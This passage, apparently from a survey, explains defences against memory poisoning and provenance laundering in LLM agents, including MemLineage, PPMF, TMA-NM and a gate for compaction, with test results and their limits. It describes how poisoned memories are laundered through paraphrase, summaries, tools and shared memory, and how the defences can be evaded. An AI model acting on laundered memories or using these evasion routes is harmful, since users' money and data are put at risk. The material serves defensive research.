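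The account number is the same in all three cases, and only its apparent source improves.

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise the authority that the defence gives to a memory. Let *D*(*x*) be the authority that defence *D* gives to memory *x*, and let *T* be any series of launderings. A non-malleable defence satisfies

*D*(*T*(*x*)) ≤ *D*(*x*)

for every memory and every series. Laundering may then lower a claim's authority but never raise it.

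### MemLineage

One way to track a claim's origin is to record what each memory derives from. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes a system in which the writer of each entry signs it and the software links it to the earlier entries it came from. The signature alone is not enough, because the bookkeeping agent's signature is genuine even when the agent saves the false account number. In Ouyang and Hou's tests, signatures stopped entries from an unregistered writer but neither of the two attacks in which the entry carried the agent's own signature.

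Each entry has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number is worse. Each link from a parent entry *p* to a new entry *c* has a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new text. The new entry takes the worst level among its strongly linked parents:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > θ }

where θ is a threshold that the developer sets. The supplier's fake page has level 3, so the agent's note about it also gets level 3, as does a later summary of that note. This continues for as long as every link in the chain stays above the threshold.

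The agent can still recall the note to answer a question. But before a sensitive action, such as a payment, MemLineage checks which memories supply the important details. It can then refuse the action, ask the user, or replace a detail with one from a trusted source. For example, it could replace the false account number with the genuine one from the company's accounting system.

Ouyang and Hou also tested MemLineage with live models. In one session, the model summarised an outside vendor's document, and in the next it received only the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex made the unwanted tool call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, no such call went through for either model. These samples are small, and zero in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

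### The provenance firewall

A single note may combine a supplier's opening hours from its website with a delivery address from the owner. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, therefore assign authority to each claim and not to the whole note. Their Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, or PPMF, gives a claim *q* no more authority than its least trusted support:

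auth(*q*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* supports *q* }

The authority levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Riskier actions need higher levels. Reading needs only external authority, while following a link or continuing a workflow needs user history. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects need a recorded confirmation from the user. Outside data keeps its low level even when a trusted tool reads it.

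When the agent proposes a payment, PPMF looks for the memories that contain the payment's account number. If several could match, it uses the least trusted one. A confirmed memory about the supplier's delivery address therefore cannot make the false account number trusted.

In a test with memories written by the model Qwen2.5-14B, 28 of 30 attacks succeeded without a defence and none with PPMF. All 12 harmless actions, which the user had confirmed, still went through. Two partial versions show why the design needs both its labels and its gate:

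- One version mentioned sources in the memory text but had no gate. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, 96.7% of attacks succeeded, even more than the 86.7% with ordinary memories.
- The other had a gate but no reliable record of sources. It blocked every attack, along with every harmless action in most of the tests.

Xu and colleagues also found that memories can be badly labelled even when few attacks succeed. In one set of tasks, only 8.3% of attacks led to a harmful action, but 99% of the stored memories presented outside content as the user's history or gave it similar authority. A more compliant model, or the same model in a later task, could still act on them.

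### TMA-NM

Louck's design, called TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), fixes a memory's authority when the software writes it. The authority depends on the channel through which the content arrived:

| Origin | What the memory may do |
|---|---|
| The user or a trusted tool | Cause actions |
| The agent's own note | Inform |
| A web page, email or other outside content | Nothing beyond appearing in answers with its source |

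A note the agent derives from outside content keeps the outside label, however the note is worded. A tool's output inherits the least trusted label among its inputs, and it counts as trusted only if all those inputs are trusted and the tool is on an approved list.

Before a consequential action, the software follows these steps:

1. Identify the value that matters for security, such as the payee of a payment.
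2. Find the retrieved memories of untrusted origin that support this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. Look for a fresh approval from the user for this exact action. If there is one, use it up and allow the action.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

In April, the important value is the account number. The agent's March note supports it, but that note has an untrusted origin because it derives from a web page. The company's accounting register and the bank's confirmation service might count as trusted sources, but neither lists the false number. The owner's instruction to pay the invoice is not enough for step 4, because an approval must name the payee's account and the amount. The software therefore refuses the payment and can ask the owner to confirm it.

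This closes the gap in Gallo's check, which accepted the April payment because the owner had asked for the invoice to be paid. An approval in TMA-NM also has a time and works only once. If the account number changes after the owner approves it, the approval no longer matches the payment.

If the supplier had really changed banks, the agent could make the payment without asking anyone once the register and the bank had both confirmed the new number. Ten copies of the supplier's web page would not be enough. Trusted sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no common data source.

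### Tests over eight models

Louck tested TMA-NM with eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He compared it with no defence and with his own versions of three other types of defence. One evaluates memories by their content, one tracks how they were derived, and one tracks untrusted data within a session but treats long-term memory as clean. Each attack type had 192 runs, 24 per model.

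| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundered attacks that succeed | Legitimate actions allowed, with trusted confirmation | Legitimate actions allowed automatically, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content score | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

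The lineage figure is an average of very different results. The lineage defence stopped manufactured agreement but failed against the other two forms of laundering, where attacks must have succeeded about 70% of the time on average.

The last column shows TMA-NM's main drawback. It always required the user's approval for legitimate actions that relied on outside information trusted sources had not confirmed. The 100% in the previous column applies only to actions whose outside information had been confirmed. Louck leaves open how often two independent trusted sources exist in practice. A small company may have only one supplier register, and the owner would then have to approve every new account number.

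A content judge might have done better with a different blocking threshold, so Louck also had a language model score each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and varied the score at which the software blocked it. This test used three models, 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

| Blocking threshold | Laundered attacks that succeed, out of 81 | Legitimate actions allowed, out of 27 |
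|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 | 18 | 24 |
| 75 | 21 | 27 |
| 100 | 45 | 27 |

No threshold stopped every attack without also blocking every legitimate action. At a threshold of 75, though, the judge blocked no legitimate actions and let through less than half as many attacks as at 100, so it could still be useful as an extra check. The choice of model also matters, since in a separate test GPT-5 flagged none of the malicious memories when used as the judge.

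Another experiment removed parts of TMA-NM one at a time. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence: 44% for blatant attacks, 28% for disguised ones and 22% for those designed with knowledge of TMA-NM. Without the step that accepts trusted confirmation, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log of the software's decisions changed neither attack success nor task completion, because the log is used only for later audits.

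Louck also ran TMA-NM with Mem0, whose rewriting can remove signs of a claim's source. The labels survived because the software kept them in its own record, outside the text that Mem0 rewrote. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. Each version completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

In a longer test, the agent looked up information and then acted on it over several turns. It acted on the poisoned value in 61.7% of 128 runs without a defence, and never with TMA-NM. TMA-NM also stopped Louck's reproductions of four published attacks. One of these, Trojan Hippo, succeeded 78% of the time both with no defence and with the lineage defence.

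### How much the results prove

These results come from a single-author preprint, and Louck wrote both the defence and the versions of the rival defences used in the comparison. Each defence is a fixed program, so the language model affects the result only through whether it attempts the harmful action. In the main test, the harness supplied each memory's origin label, and TMA-NM blocks the action by design when that label is correct. The zeros therefore show that the program follows its rule, but not that a real product would label every memory correctly.

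Xu and colleagues' results have a similar limit. In their largest test, with 3,680 web pages, every harmless action had a recorded confirmation and no harmful action did, so a gate that checks those records should separate the two perfectly.

The comparison with lineage is also less conclusive than it looks. In Louck's version, a paraphrase removes the link to the untrusted page, and the software trusts any note without a link. MemLineage can fail this way when a language model judges the links. But in Ouyang and Hou's main tests, MemLineage linked a new note to everything the agent had just retrieved, so a paraphrase did not remove the link. Louck's 47% therefore does not measure MemLineage as Ouyang and Hou tested it.

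Louck tried a stricter lineage rule that refuses any action whose origin is unclear. It cut the success rate of attacks through the agent's own summary from 78% to 0%, but attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time. The rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. He argues that a lineage system would solve the problem if it labelled tool outputs by their inputs, but he would count such a system as a version of TMA-NM, so the disagreement is partly about naming.

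The mathematical evidence covers a small model of an agent's memory, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. A program checked all 3,270 states that TMA-NM could reach and found no violation. For defences based on content or removable links, it found a short path to a harmful action, in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and then acts on it. Louck extends the result to larger memories with a further machine check and a partly handwritten argument. But these results all assume correct labels, so they don't show whether the software will label a real web page or email correctly.

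Some attacks described earlier would violate that assumption. The text in Microsoft's promotional links and a forged email that a user pastes into the chat would both carry the user's label. The package in Cisco's attack on Claude Code would bypass the labelling software.

PPMF's tests give some idea of what happens when labels are missing or wrong. When 20% of the origin records were missing, PPMF treated those memories as unknown. No attack succeeded, but the share of harmless actions completed fell to 81.4%. Forging 10% of the user confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through, and understating the risk of 10% of actions let 11.2% through.

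Louck requires two trusted sources partly so that one compromised source is not enough for an attack to succeed. In his test, attacks never succeeded with one compromised source but succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. However, this protection starts only at step 3, so if a compromised accounting system supplies the false account number itself, the software labels the number as trusted and allows the payment at step 2. Louck acknowledges that a fully compromised trusted tool could make an untrusted value appear trusted.

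### Which notes derive from untrusted text?

Since a model cannot reliably name the sources of its own notes, the software has to estimate them. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways:

- Link the new note to everything the agent retrieved or received from a tool just before writing it.
- Ask a second model how much each earlier text influenced the note.
- Measure how strongly the model attended to each text while writing, which requires access to the model's internal workings.

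The first method misses the least but marks too much. A second model can be more selective, but it may become less certain as the agent repeatedly rewrites the same claim. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose link weights were

*w*ₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

at step *k*. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted mark survived three rewrites, where the weight was 0.44, but not five, where it was 0.22. At that point, MemLineage found no strong link and treated the note as trusted. A lower threshold keeps the mark for longer, at the risk of marking notes that the page hardly influenced. This test used prescribed weights, so it does not show how quickly a real judge would lose the trail.

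An attacker can also try to weaken a link. In another test, the link to the untrusted text had a weight of only 0.2, while the links to trusted texts were strong, and the harmful action went through. It also went through when the agent saved a note without naming a source or having just retrieved one. A stricter setting refused sensitive actions based on notes with no recorded source, but it also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

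TMA-NM and PPMF face a related problem when the agent acts, because they may fail to find the memory behind the action. An account number is easy to match because the same digits appear in the memory and the payment. But in one of Louck's studies, TMA-NM found the relevant memory by comparing text, and he notes that an attacker could disguise a value to avoid a match. The agent might also assemble the value from several memories that each contain only part of it. If the software finds no untrusted memory supporting the action, step 2 allows it.

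As written, the rule also focuses on the values used in an action and may not cover the reason for taking it. For example, a false note could claim that the supplier now requires payment in advance. The agent might then pay a genuine account too early, even though every payment detail came from a trusted source.

### When a mixed session becomes untrusted

When it is unclear whether a stored claim derives from outside text, the safest approach is to mark everything in a session as untrusted once the agent has read such text. As under Biba's low-water mark policy, this includes anything the owner dictates afterwards.

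Ouyang and Hou tested how many legitimate actions origin labels would block. They used 13 actions, including payments, emails, file access and data sent to other services, in sessions that mixed trusted and untrusted material. Marking the whole context as untrusted blocked all 13. Checking the source of each detail allowed nine of them and still rejected every value the attacker had supplied.

With separate checks, the agent can pay a genuine bill even if an untrusted note is nearby. If an attacker has replaced the recipient, the software can restore the one on the bill, but it still refuses the payment when the only evidence is external. Ouyang and Hou tried this repair on six banking tasks with GPT-5.3 Codex. The agent completed five, compared with four when the software only refused bad payments. But the researchers supplied the correct bill details as the trusted source, and a real company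 would need a reliable connection to such records.

Coarse labels cause similar problems outside memory. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a system that labels each tool as high or low confidentiality to prevent leaks. Once an agent has read a public bug report, SAMOS refuses to let it open a private code repository. This stops a malicious report from exposing private data, but it would also hinder a developer who needs private code to fix the bug. Ntousakis suggests opening a separate session with another agent when a task needs both public and private information.

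Over-marking can also let attackers trigger unnecessary approval requests. Suppose an outsider publishes the supplier's genuine account number, and the agent saves it next to the owner's own record. TMA-NM would then find untrusted support for the correct number. Without two trusted confirmations, it would ask the owner about a payment that previously needed no approval. A few such requests are harmless, but people who see many tend to stop reading them. Xu and colleagues did not test this effect with PPMF.

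### Authorisation after compaction

The user's own words are easier to protect if the software copies them instead of letting a model rewrite them. Fei and colleagues use this approach for compaction. In their rent example, the policy Progent derived from the summary usually allowed the attacker's account, but the policy it derived from the user's original messages never did. Their defence, the witnessed-request gate, therefore gives the agent the summary but gives Progent only the original messages.

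It works in three stages:

1. When a user's message arrives, the software numbers it and adds a tag computed with a secret key that the agent cannot read.
2. At compaction, the software copies all the tagged messages unchanged and signs the ordered list.
3. Before Progent derives a new policy, the gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, Progent permits no actions.

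The tags stop an attacker from inventing a message from the user, and the check on order stops an attacker from replaying an old one. Counting the messages stops anyone from leaving out the latest, in which the user might have cancelled a payment.

Fei and colleagues tested the gate in 40 attacked sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks. When Progent used the summary as the user's request, seven attacks succeeded and the agent completed nine tasks. With the gate, no attack succeeded when the agent read the summary, and it completed 13 or 19 tasks, depending on where the summary appeared in the conversation. With the gate and an agent that worked only from the user's messages, the agent completed 26 tasks, compared with 27 without compaction. One attack succeeded in that setting, but it also succeeded without compaction.

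In the rent example, GPT-5.4 mini sent money to the attacker's account in 33 of 80 sessions under the policy from the summary. Under the gate's policy, the model tried 34 times, and the software blocked every attempt. The checks take less than half a millisecond per request. The main AgentDojo tests used a small, older agent model, and Fei and colleagues have not yet built the gate into a commercial agent.

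The tags also matter for memory files. Fei and colleagues built a simpler filter, modelled on one in OpenAI's Codex, that keeps user messages and drops summaries. The filter worked as well as the gate within a single running program. But when the agent could write to a memory file or saved session that the software later read as the user's messages, the filter accepted old messages that an attacker had copied there, while the gate rejected them.

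For the supplier's invoice, the gate can establish that the owner asked for the payment, but not which account is correct, because the owner left that to the agent's memory. Fei and colleagues prove that their limit on spotting imitations still applies when the user never gave the value, so the account number in memory has to be judged by the source of the document it came from, which the origin label records.

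### False answers and shared memory

TMA-NM does not stop an untrusted memory from influencing what the agent tells its user. Louck's guarantee does not cover these answers, and he reports that biased answers remained common under every defence he tested. His design shows the source with the answer, but the user has to notice the source and judge it correctly. PPMF also lets external claims support low-risk uses such as reading and recall.

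A false answer can still lead to a harmful action outside the agent's control. If the owner asks for the supplier's account number, the agent may repeat the false one, and the owner may type it into the bank's website. The owner might also copy the number into the chat and tell the agent to pay that account. The software would then record the number as the user's own, and the owner would have unknowingly hidden its untrusted origin. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick a user into a genuine confirmation, which they leave to better confirmation screens.

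Neither TMA-NM nor PPMF covers memory shared between agents. Suppose the bookkeeping agent passes the false account number to a separate payments agent. If the second agent's software labels the message only as coming from a trusted agent, the label no longer shows that the number came from the web page. Louck proposes that the agents' labelling systems recognise one another's labels, but he has not built or tested this.
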